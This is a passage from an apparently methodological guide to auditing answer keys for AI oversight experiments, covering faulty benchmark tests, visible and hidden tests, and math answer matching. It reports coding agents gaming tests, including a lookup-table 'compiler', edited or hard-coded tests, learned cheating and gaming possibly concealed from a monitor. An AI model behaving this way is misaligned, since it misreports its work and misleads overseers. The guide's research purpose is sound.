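One of the clear errors was in a patch for the mathematics library SymPy. In a certain mode, the library reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. The patch stopped these false reports by switching off the check in that mode, so the library also accepted coordinates that were in fact imaginary.

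In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a system to strengthen the tests. A language model writes new tests and loosens any that depend on incidental details of the developers' fix. Program slicing then finds the lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and the model writes tests for any of those lines that no test has run. Next, the model writes adversarial mutants, which are plausible patches that pass the original tests but are meant to contain a fault. Three models vote on whether each mutant is wrong, and the system adds tests to reject the wrong ones that still pass the strengthened tests.

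The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading systems, or 19.8%. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it fifth. The initial new tests exposed at least one bad patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Tests for unreached lines raised this only to 198, while the mutants raised it to 251.

It is less certain that all 2,184 rejected patches are wrong. A manual check showed that the new tests for 53 tasks were too specific, and Yu and colleagues corrected them by hand. Leaving out those tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. Yu and colleagues also examined 100 rejected patches and assigned every one to a type of error, mostly faulty logic (47) or an incomplete fix (35). Wang, Pradel and Liu reached a much less confident verdict, leaving two-thirds of their sample unsettled.

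Reviewers might disagree about whether some of the rejected patches are wrong. For example, the new tests rejected 25 patches to Django, a web framework, because the patches did not convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a text password, and whether a numeric password should also work depends partly on what the task asked for. The 19.8% figure therefore probably includes some patches that a reasonable reviewer would accept, and it leaves out faulty patches that the new tests also miss.

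Rechecking patches that passed can reveal only false passes. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a review that started from failures. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct patch did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

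In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't in the description, so any patch that uses another name fails. In another, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed at once, but only one of them is in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model found difficult. It implies about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, according to its *SWE-bench Verified*.

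Over-specific tests also favor models that have memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned both the parameter and the later Django release that introduced it. If an experimenter collects passing programs from such tasks, most of them may be memorized.

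*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) estimated how much hidden requirements raise failure rates. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger programming projects, 25 of 98 graded milestones had a test that relied on a name or file path that nobody could infer from the description. The affected parts of the code failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the problem. In four other benchmarks, a third or more of the tasks were affected when the descriptions were release notes or model-written summaries, but almost none were when people had screened the tasks against their tests or written them to match.

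OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but it withdrew the recommendation in July, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken. In the audit, engineers named tests that check too little as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in only 4.1%. Agents may be worse at noticing a missing test than an unfair one.

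Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". It runs only 484 of the benchmark's tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its systems. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, observes that developers keep publishing scores on these benchmarks, with footnotes about possible memorization. He also notes that OpenAI did not release its findings for individual tasks. Experimenters therefore cannot drop the tasks OpenAI found flawed, but the stronger tests from Yu and colleagues are public.

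### Finding faults with debate transcripts

BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks, with an average of 5.6 tests each and a reported branch coverage of 99%. Elasky and colleagues found problems in more than half of the tasks while building a corrected version, BigCodeBench+ (BCB+). They ran a debate on every task and saved both debaters' programs, their arguments and the test results. A language model then read each transcript together with the task description, the tests and the reference solution, and looked for flaws in the task. They used debates because the task itself may be at fault when careful debaters disagree, or when they agree on a program that fails.

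The model flagged 646 tasks (57%), some for more than one problem. It recorded 552 ambiguous descriptions, 358 faulty tests and 243 tests weak enough for a trivial program to pass.

One task asks for a series of values covering a range of dates, including both the start and end dates. January 1 to January 10 is ten days, but the test required nine values. Both debaters produced ten and the judge approved, but their answers failed the test. Another test required three output files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows.

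The researchers revised the description or the tests of 768 tasks and excluded four. They discarded any new test that the reference solution failed. Sometimes changing the description was the easiest repair, and in the date task they reworded it to match the existing test.

In the researchers' experiments on an earlier version of the set, judges who heard a debate accepted 90% of the wrong answers, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. The researchers now attribute this gap to faulty descriptions and tests. If they are right, some of debate's apparent weakness came from errors in the answer key.

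The 57% figure warrants some caution because a language model did the flagging. A second model reviewed five transcripts and agreed on all five, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 57% to 100%. The process also rediscovered nine of ten bugs that users had reported publicly. This is good evidence that it finds real faults, but it does not show how often the process raises false alarms. The process also missed some faults, since a later review found that 122 of the 494 tasks the first review had cleared, about a quarter, needed better tests.

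Using debates to correct an answer key that will later score debates also risks leaving in faults that only another kind of assistance would expose. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by using other tasks for their main comparison. Anyone using the same tasks could at least collect the transcripts from different models and finish the repairs before judging begins.

### Auditing a test suite

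An experimenter can combine these methods to check an answer key before any judge sees a program. The easiest check is to run the reference solutions in the environment the experiment will use. A correct solution that fails points to a faulty or over-specific test, or to a technical problem. If several independently written solutions are available, running them all is useful because a test that depends on one solution's details will often reject another. The experimenter can also run a few trivial programs, such as one that always returns an empty list, to make sure they fail.

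Repeated runs reveal flaky tests, but not reliably. Wang, Pradel and Liu ran suspicious tests 20 times. A test that fails at random 5% of the time still has a 36% chance of passing all 20 runs.

The next step is to generate more test inputs. A validator should check that they obey the rules of the problem, and a trusted reference solution should supply the expected outputs. Language models are still unreliable at working out these outputs. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), the expected output was right in 75.6% of model-written tests for APPS problems and 70.8% for CodeContests problems. If errors occurred independently at the APPS rate, a correct program would fail at least one of five such tests about 75% of the time. Running the enlarged suite on mutants of the reference solution, which are copies with deliberate errors, can then show which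 mistakes it still misses.

The experimenter should also run programs that passed the same task on the new inputs and compare their outputs. If two programs give different outputs, at least one is wrong or the task description leaves that case open. Agreement is weaker evidence because the programs may share a mistake, particularly when one model wrote them all.

People need to review a random sample of the programs by hand, because a targeted sample, such as the tasks a strong model failed, is good for finding faults but cannot give an error rate for the whole set. The sample should include programs that failed the tests as well as programs that passed, and reviewers should judge each program before seeing its test results. Besides "correct" and "incorrect", reviewers need a third option for cases that the task description does not settle. Tasks with many such cases are best removed, since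 a judge cannot fairly be marked wrong on them.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 programs pass, and reviewers examine 100 passes and 100 failures chosen at random. They find that four of the passes are wrong and seven of the failures are correct. Scaling up to all 1,000 programs gives these estimates:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 576 | 24 | 600 |
| Failed the tests | 28 | 372 | 400 |
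| **Total** | **604** | **396** | **1,000** |

The estimated false-pass rate is 24 out of 396, or 6.1%, and the estimated false-fail rate is 28 out of 604, or 4.6%. Samples of 100 leave a good deal of uncertainty, which the Wilson interval expresses. For an observed share $\hat{p}$ in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

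Four wrong programs among 100 passes give an interval of 1.6% to 9.8% for the share of passing programs that are wrong. If the other sample's estimate is exactly right, the false-pass rate lies between about 2.5% and 14%. Even if reviewers found no wrong programs, the interval for the share of passing programs that are wrong would extend to 3.7%.

The reviewers should draw their sample from the programs that the judges will see. If the experimenter has kept only pairs that people find difficult, these will include unusually many passing programs that look wrong, and some of those will be wrong. The error rate for all 1,000 programs would then underestimate the error rate for the programs in the experiment.

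## Deciding who sees which tests, and detecting programs written to pass them

A test suite that catches nearly all ordinary mistakes can become unreliable once the author model has access to it. The model can then write a program that passes the known tests without doing what the task asks, which is called test gaming. Even a model that tries to do the task will tend to fix the mistakes the tests reveal and leave the others. Experimenters therefore often split the tests into visible ones, which the author model can run while it works, and hidden ones, which only the experimenter has and uses to judge whether the program is correct.

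The critic and the judge can also gain an unfair advantage from the tests. A reasonable default for the whole experiment looks like this:

| Who may see it? | Author model | Critic | Judge | Effect of breaking the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Yes | Yes | Yes | A participant without it has to guess what the program should do. |
| Visible tests | Yes | Only if the judge has them | In every condition or in none | A critic with tests that the judge lacks may help only by passing on what they contain. |
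| Results of the visible tests | Yes | Only if the judge has them | In every condition or in none | If only assisted judges get the results, the measured uplift includes the value of the results. |
| Hidden tests | No | No | No | The author model can game them, so the key records wrong programs as correct. The critic can quote a failing input without finding the bug. The judge can try the key's own inputs. |
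| Results of the hidden tests | No | No | No | The author model can revise until it passes. The critic can pass on the verdict, and the judge can copy it. |

Giving every judge the visible tests and their results resembles ordinary code review, where the reviewer usually knows that the tests pass and looks for problems the tests missed. Withholding them makes judging harder and gives the critic more room to help.

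A leak distorts a comparison more when it helps only one side. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), coding agents extended software whose earlier parts were written either by people or by an agent. In a first run, the tests for earlier requests stayed in the project folder, where they revealed names and conventions that later requests relied on. This raised scores by 4–5 percentage points for the two models with usable data, but equally for both kinds of software, so the comparison between them hardly changed. In an oversight experiment, a leak to the author model often has a similarly small effect on the comparison, because judges in every condition see the same programs. A leak to the critic helps only the assisted judges, so it directly inflates the measured uplift.

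The researchers closed the leak by copying the agent's work before any hidden tests entered its workspace, then grading a disposable copy.

Hidden tests can also leak through publication. When OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about SWE-bench Verified, each reproduced the original human-written fix for at least one task. Gemini did so given only the task's identifier. The tests are in the same public projects as the fixes, so a model may already have seen them even if they are withheld during the task.

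### How revision turns luck into bias

If the visible tests are a random sample of inputs and the author model has never seen them, a program's score on them may be too high or too low by chance. Over many programs, these errors roughly cancel out, but not if the model, or a search procedure running it, keeps whichever program scores best.

Suppose a search produces 1,000 faulty programs, each of which works on 70% of inputs, and runs 20 visible tests on each. A single program passes all 20 with probability $0.7^{20}$, or about 0.08%, and the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 55%. If one does, the search returns it, even though it works on only 70% of other inputs. This calculation treats the tests as independent, but real programs tend to fail related tests together, which makes a lucky perfect score more likely.

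No model in this example tries to cheat. The bias comes from selecting on the visible score, and feedback makes the selection more efficient because each failed test tells the model what to change. (The model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing the two easiest tests is an extreme case.)

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study by the same researchers that tracked this process over time. Models repeatedly revised small programs for graphics processors to make them run faster in isolation, while the researchers separately measured whether the changes sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks where the programs ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

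### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of this problem is the difference between a program's two pass rates:

$$\text{gap} = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{hidden pass rate}$$

A program that passes all 20 visible tests but only 14 of 20 hidden tests has a gap of 30 percentage points. If the experimenter split one pool of 40 tests at random and the program was written without access to either half, all six failures would land in the hidden half only about 1% of the time. This is true even if a single bug caused all six, because the calculation depends only on how the experimenter divided the tests. Chance in the split is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but it could still come from honestly fixing bugs that the visible tests revealed.

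Along with the average gap, an experimenter should report the share of programs that pass all the visible tests but fail at least one hidden test, because the gap does not show how many programs are wrong. If every program passes all 20 visible tests and 19 of the 20 hidden ones, the average gap is only five points, but every program counts as wrong under the key because it failed a test.

### Three causes of a gap

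Suppose again that the task is to recognize leap years and that the visible tests cover 2020, 2023 and 2024. A model could pass them with this function:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year in (2020, 2024)
```

This is test gaming, because the function contains the expected answers and no rule for other years. A function that returns true for every year divisible by 4 also passes, but it is an honest attempt at the rule that fails to generalize. The first function would fail a hidden test for 2016, and the second would fail one for 1900.

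A correct function can also pass the visible tests but fail a hidden one that requires something that isn't in the task description, in which case the key wrongly records the function as a fail.

Under the rule in *Relic* (2026), hidden tests are fair if the experimenter hides the test cases but not the requirements. For example, if the description says that a program must read all valid JSON files, an unfamiliar JSON file is a fair test. If it asks for JSON and CSV, testing the program on another format, such as YAML, is unfair.

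*TestJack* (2026) classifies the behavior that a benchmark's official tests miss as stated, implied or incidental. A program must do what the description states, but it need not copy incidental details of the reference solution. Disputes mostly concern what the description implies, such as whether a function should accept an empty list.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, check whether every correct fix that competent developers might write from the description alone would pass the tests. One task they examined requires a date-entry component not to crash on an enormous year. Its test accepts only the output "0-0-0", although the description does not say what the component should return.

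Aggarwal and Hu had two language models assess whether each task's tests were too demanding, and flagged the task if both answered yes. On tasks with known labels, the procedure caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 systems solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 88% of the others.

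A low success rate could mean that the flagged tasks are hard, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% passed. Some of those may still be wrong, because loosening a test can let bad patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference still suggests that many rejected patches on the flagged tasks were correct.

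### SpecBench

SpecBench is an attempt to measure gaming on larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for JSON files (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines), with an average of 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones per task. The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test might use all three in one query.

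Zhao and colleagues say that the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the description. They interpret any positive gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, a broader term for raising a measured score without achieving its purpose. Most of the systems had nearly perfect visible scores but very different hidden scores. Models with lower scores on a general knowledge test had larger gaps, and even the strongest models had some gap.

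The gap also grew with the size of the reference solution. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, and the body gives 27. According to the body, this trend is for the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, and not for the typical run. Code size leaves most of the variation unexplained (R-squared 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

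In the most striking case, the coding agent Codex had to build a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a machine can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure compared only visible scores, so it dropped that compiler.

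Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the author model built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts did not share information about the tables. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate.

Adding visible tests did not reliably solve the problem. Adding tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task.

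### Whether the gap measures gaming

Tests that combine features are harder to pass, and this alone can produce a gap in pass rates. Suppose a database has three features that each work on 90% of queries and fail independently. Tests of a single feature would pass 90% of the time, while tests that need all three would pass about 73% of the time. This 17-point gap would appear even if the author model had never seen a test.

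A case study in SpecBench comes close to this situation. Claude Opus 4.6 had built a C compiler under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Gaming the visible tests cannot explain this 14.5-point gap, because they were not used to build the compiler. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, and the test suite used in its development did not check for this.

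Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it seems closer to an ordinary gap in coverage. The figure is still a useful rough baseline for comparison with the median gap of 55 points among autonomous agents on the same task. The baseline is probably low, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the suite that the compiler's developers had used.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. One of their examples is a genuine but incomplete solution that sorts a list of numbers and limits how fast they can rise, as the task requires, but does not set the first number to 1. Another program games the tests by listing the visible inputs with their expected outputs and returning zero for everything else.

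To measure gaming exactly, Khalifa and colleagues built a small environment around an arithmetic puzzle. The model can change both the file with the puzzle and the file with the program that checks the answer. A separate check on the original puzzle then shows whether the model solved it.

The researchers first trained models on 15,599 examples from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which had passed the editable check, about 1.2% of them by cheating. After further training that rewarded passing the check, one 7-billion-parameter model cheated on 96% of puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before training, the rate stayed near zero. One of the other models hardly cheated despite training on the same examples. The amount of cheating in an experiment may therefore depend heavily on how the developer trained the author model, so a pilot with that model is a much better guide than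 a rate from another model.

A program can also game the tests and still pass the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 difficult contest problems and let them read and edit the visible tests. The researchers had randomly set aside 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, as hidden tests. On three problems, Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test with a shortcut that did not solve the general problem.

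Gabor and colleagues call such programs "heuristic solutions" and do not count them as outright reward hacking. A typical example checks every possibility for small inputs and returns a fixed answer for large ones. These programs can pass the hidden tests because splitting the tests at random gives both halves the same weaknesses.

Across the three agents, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Gabor and colleagues classified seven as reward hacking and three as heuristic solutions. Three more used a correct but slow method, and one missed an edge case. Five of the seven reward hacks came from just nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's rules. Repairing faulty tests may therefore reduce reward hacking as well as the number of correct programs that fail.

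If tests are split at random into visible and hidden sets, a program written without access to them should, on average, pass both sets at the same rate. An average gap across many programs therefore shows that using the visible tests biased the results. Hidden tests of a different kind from the visible ones, as in SpecBench, find more faults but do not show whether access to the visible tests caused them. An experimenter can use both kinds of hidden test and report the results separately.

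### Kinds of gaming

In tasks based on real software projects, an author model can do more than memorize expected outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed how one of the team's models worked on training tasks and distinguished seven kinds of behavior. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of runs overall.

| Behavior | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the program to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
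| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the change to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the system that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the original solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing the tests or expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only the two kinds that involve finding an outside solution had above-average pass rates. This does not show that the other five are harmless or ineffective, because a model may resort to them mostly on tasks it cannot solve.

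The behaviors also affect an answer key differently. A program fitted to the visible tests is often wrong, while a retrieved solution may be correct, in which case a judge should accept it. But a retrieved solution is a human's work and may not contain the mistakes that the author model would make. If many programs are copies, the experiment measures how well judges evaluate human code.

The Qwen Team then penalized suspicious behavior during training, using a monitor that reviewed each run. Across three benchmarks, the share of runs that passed the tests while triggering the monitor fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But the team used the same monitoring approach for training and measurement, so the runs that didn't trigger the monitor could include gaming that the model had learned to conceal. Checking some runs with an independent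 monitor or human reviewers would help show whether this happened.

### Tests that contradict the description

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests so that a program could pass only by violating the task description. This removes the need to infer why a program passed. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected output, for example requiring 3 where the correct answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original check and added one that contradicted it. They instructed models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a flaw.

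The researchers made both versions for 103 contest problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded altered tests that either the original fix or an unchanged program could pass.

GPT-5 passed the altered tests on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. Some models edited the tests despite the instructions. Others wrote special cases for the test inputs, changed how the program compared values, or made it return different answers on repeated calls.

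Small changes to the set-up had a large effect on the rate. On the conflicting contest problems, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, allowing the model to stop and ask for human help reduced the rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and preserved those scores, but models could still write special cases.

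These figures show what models from 2025 did when honest success was impossible, so they are weak evidence of how often models game ordinary tasks. In EvilGenie, Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded test answers on 0.7% of the problems with sound tests. Gabor and colleagues also point out that in many of the ImpossibleBench violations, the model corrected a wrong test, which is arguably useful even though the instructions prohibited it.

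An experimenter could use these results as a source of programs that are certain to be wrong, but only if the model could not change the tests. A model that corrects an altered test may have written a correct program, which the judge should accept.

Weaker models have larger gaps in SpecBench, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more in ImpossibleBench, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The studies used different models and tasks, but the contrast fits the view that SpecBench's gap mostly reflects how well a model can build large programs, while ImpossibleBench more directly measures how readily it breaks the rules.

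### Comparing methods of detection

Hidden tests take few resources to run and are good at exposing memorized answers. In EvilGenie, no program that hard-coded the test answers passed all the hidden tests when the problem's tests were sound. But the hidden tests missed the three heuristic solutions and raised four false alarms among the 14 disagreements. They also cannot show whether a model obtained a correct program by improper means.

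A model reviewer can examine the code and, if the experimenter provides it, the record of how the author model worked. GPT-5 did well in this role in EvilGenie. Across 308 programs from two agents, it missed two of the 12 confirmed to have been written to pass the tests, and it raised three false alarms. Both misses and two of the false alarms involved programming problems whose tests were faulty.

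Larger projects are harder to review. In ImpossibleBench, model reviewers caught 86–89% of violations on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks, which involve larger codebases. In one missed case, the task was to replace outdated database settings with new ones, but an altered test required an outdated setting to take priority. The model that wrote the code followed the test and gave the explanation that this preserved compatibility with older software. The reviewer accepted the explanation, although the code contradicted the task.

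A simple search for suspicious actions can narrow what needs review but raises many false alarms. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, searched the runs of a small coding model for actions such as editing test files, and flagged 21.3% of them. A majority vote of three language models confirmed attempted gaming in only 2.5%. None of the attempts succeeded, partly because the system restored the original tests before grading.

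Researchers usually evaluate these methods against human judgments, but people review only some of the cases. Gabor and colleagues reviewed 27 cases, nearly all flagged by an automated method, and only spot-checked the rest. Their error rates for model reviewers therefore leave out gaming that every method missed. In *Countdown-Code*, human annotators and a model reviewer agreed fairly well on whether programs were gaming the tests. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81.

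Some disagreement is unavoidable because people can't always tell from a program's code why a model wrote it. A function that always returns 1 could be a deliberate shortcut or a poor guess at the rule. The judge should reject it either way, so an experimenter can often establish that a program is wrong without determining why the model wrote it.

### Rules for an oversight experiment

The experimenter should freeze the hidden tests before sampling any programs for the judges. The initial audit can use programs from a pilot or from a different author model. If a later review finds an unfair hidden test, the experimenter should correct it for every program before looking at the judges' verdicts, and report the results under both versions of the answer key.

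The experimenter should tell the author model that the task description takes priority over the visible tests, and give it a way to report any conflict between the two. Making the visible tests read-only prevents the simplest form of tampering. For grading, the experimenter should copy the finished program into a clean workspace with the original tests.

The experimenter should report the visible and hidden pass rates, both per test and per program, and explain how they divided the tests. Reviewers who don't know what the judges decided should then inspect every program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one. They should also inspect a random sample of programs that passed both sets, because some shortcuts pass the hidden tests too.

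Suppose 300 programs pass all the visible tests and 60 of them fail a hidden test. Reviewers find that 12 of the 60 gamed the tests, 33 contain honest mistakes, and 15 are correct but failed because a test was unfair. A judge who rejects the 45 wrong programs and accepts the 15 correct ones makes no errors, but would score only 75% on these 60 programs against the uncorrected key, which marks them all as wrong.

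The judges' accuracy is also worth reporting separately for gamed programs and honest mistakes. If a critic helps judges catch all 12 gamed programs but none of the 33 honest mistakes, it may have learned only to recognize lists of memorized answers.

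## Using final answers and formal proofs as the answer key in mathematics

Many mathematics problems have a number or a short formula as their final answer. In answer matching, a program compares this answer with a stored one almost instantly. This takes even less computation than running tests, but it doesn't check the rest of the solution, and it misjudges the final answer itself surprisingly often.

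### Matching final answers

Suppose the stored answer is 1/2 and the author model ends its solution with "The probability is 0.5." The program first extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a box that the model was instructed to draw, or for a phrase such as "the answer is". It then normalizes the answer by removing meaningless differences, such as extra spaces or the closing period, and tests whether the two answers are equivalent. A simple text comparison fails here because "0.5" and "1/2" are different strings. A better program also compares numerical values, or uses algebra software to check whether one formula minus the other equals zero.

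Each step can cause a false fail. Extraction can fail if the model doesn't box its answer. Normalization may leave a unit in place, so "5 cm" doesn't match "5". The equivalence test may not match 12/36 with 1/3.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that preserved their meaning, so any rejection was a mistake. Four common checking programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two were configurations of the same software library, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the cases. In the library's default configuration, which accepted 1/2 but rejected 1/2 followed by a period, 93% of the mistakes came from spaces and punctuation.

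Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for real output. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of earlier measurements, is more useful for estimating those rates. It reports that on mathematics, rule-based programs accepted 86–93% of right answers on average, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. Such programs do much worse when answers are less uniform. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that three such programs accepted only 35%, 47% and 58% of the right answers on a more varied set of questions.

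The review also describes an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were right. This figure is compatible with the lower error rates for mathematics because it is a share of the rejections. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time and the program rejects 12% of right answers. Out of 100 answers, the program rejects about 10 right ones and 15 wrong ones, so 40% of its rejections are mistakes. *TinyV* (2025) lists differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common causes of these mistakes.

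False fails lower good judges' scores, but they are easy to find because a person can usually compare two short answers in a few seconds. They also cluster on particular problems. *Checking the Checkers* gives a correlation of 0.53 between checking failures on eight attempts at the same problem, though the problem's difficulty may explain part of this. Correcting the stored answer or the matching rule for a few problems can therefore remove many false fails.

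False passes are rarer, but reading the rejected answers won't reveal them. One of the programs that Xin tested treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the stored answer was below 10,000, but accepted all such answers when the stored answer was 10,000 or more. Counting problems often have answers that large, and off-by-one errors are common in them.

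Guessed and leaked answers are harder to deal with. A guess on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, and a model can often guess a formula from a few small cases. An answer can leak through training data or the wording of the problem. In all these cases the model's answer matches the stored one, so a better matching program would not help.

### What a sound objection does to the score

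Suppose that, out of 100 attempts by an author model, 20 contain a sound argument and all 20 reach the right answer. Eight of the other 80 also reach it, through luck, memory or two mistakes that cancel out. Then 28 attempts have the right answer, and eight of those, or about 29%, are unsound.

If a share $s$ of attempts is sound and a share $g$ of the unsound ones reaches the right answer anyway, the unsound share of the right answers is

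$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

| Sound attempts ($s$) | Unsound attempts that reach the right answer ($g$) | Right answers that are unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 10% | 29% |
| 5% | 10% | 66% |
| 20% | 50% (a yes-or-no question) | 67% |

The problem gets worse as tasks get harder for the author model, and judges need help most on hard tasks.

Suppose a critic finds every flaw in the 100 attempts and the judges always believe it. Without the critic, the judges accept all 28 right answers and 10 of the 72 wrong ones.

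| | Judge alone | Judge with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 20 sound attempts | 20 | 20 |
| Accepts, of 8 unsound attempts with the right answer | 8 | 0 |
| Accepts, of 72 attempts with a wrong answer | 10 | 0 |
| **Score against the final answers** | **90%** | **92%** |
| **Score against the soundness of the argument** | **82%** | **100%** |

The perfect critic raises the judge's accuracy on arguments by 18 percentage points, but scoring by final answers gives an uplift of only two. If the unaided judge had accepted five wrong answers instead of 10, the score would have dropped from 95% to 92% with the critic's help, and the critic would seem harmful. An experimenter who used this score to choose between critics would prefer one that did not point out bad reasoning when the final answer was right.

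Whether the key is wrong about those eight attempts depends on what the experimenter asked. If the question was "Is the final answer right?", the key is correct, and a judge should treat a flaw in the argument as evidence, but not proof, that the answer is wrong. If the question was "Is this solution valid?", the eight attempts are false passes. Judges and the critic both need to know which question they are answering.

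### How often right answers lack a valid proof

The best direct measurement comes from *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5,062 model-written proofs for 1,010 problems, mostly from school-level competitions. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level, marked each proof as correct or incorrect. For 112 problems with a final answer, the researchers kept only solutions that reached it and had the judges check the reasoning.

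Three models had similar scores on final answers, but their scores diverged when a valid proof was also required. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its score. OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, and only 59.5% of its answers came with a correct proof, so roughly a third of its right answers lacked one. The invented figure of 29% is therefore realistic for o3 but far too high for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both were good models in 2025. An experimenter can't tell from final answers alone how often an author model's right answers lack a valid proof, and has to read a sample of its solutions.

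Some failed proofs contain no false statement but leave out a step that the argument needs. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those.

In the Ramanujan Challenge, a contest in the summer of 2026, the organizers published ten formulas for constants such as π and asked for proofs. They had already proved eight of the formulas privately. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers found 54 of the 137 proofs submitted for those eight formulas correct, 30 partly correct and 53 seriously flawed. An answer key that compared only final formulas would have passed all 137, because participants were given the formulas. Participants chose what to submit and nearly all seem to have used AI, so the 39% of proofs that were correct is not the success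 rate of any particular model.

Research problems often have only a yes-or-no answer to check against a key, or no final answer at all. First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) covers the ten problems used in June. One asked whether a certain space is contractible, and another asked for a proof or disproof that a random process has at most one stable distribution. A random guess would be right half the time on either question. Other problems stated the result and asked only for a proof.

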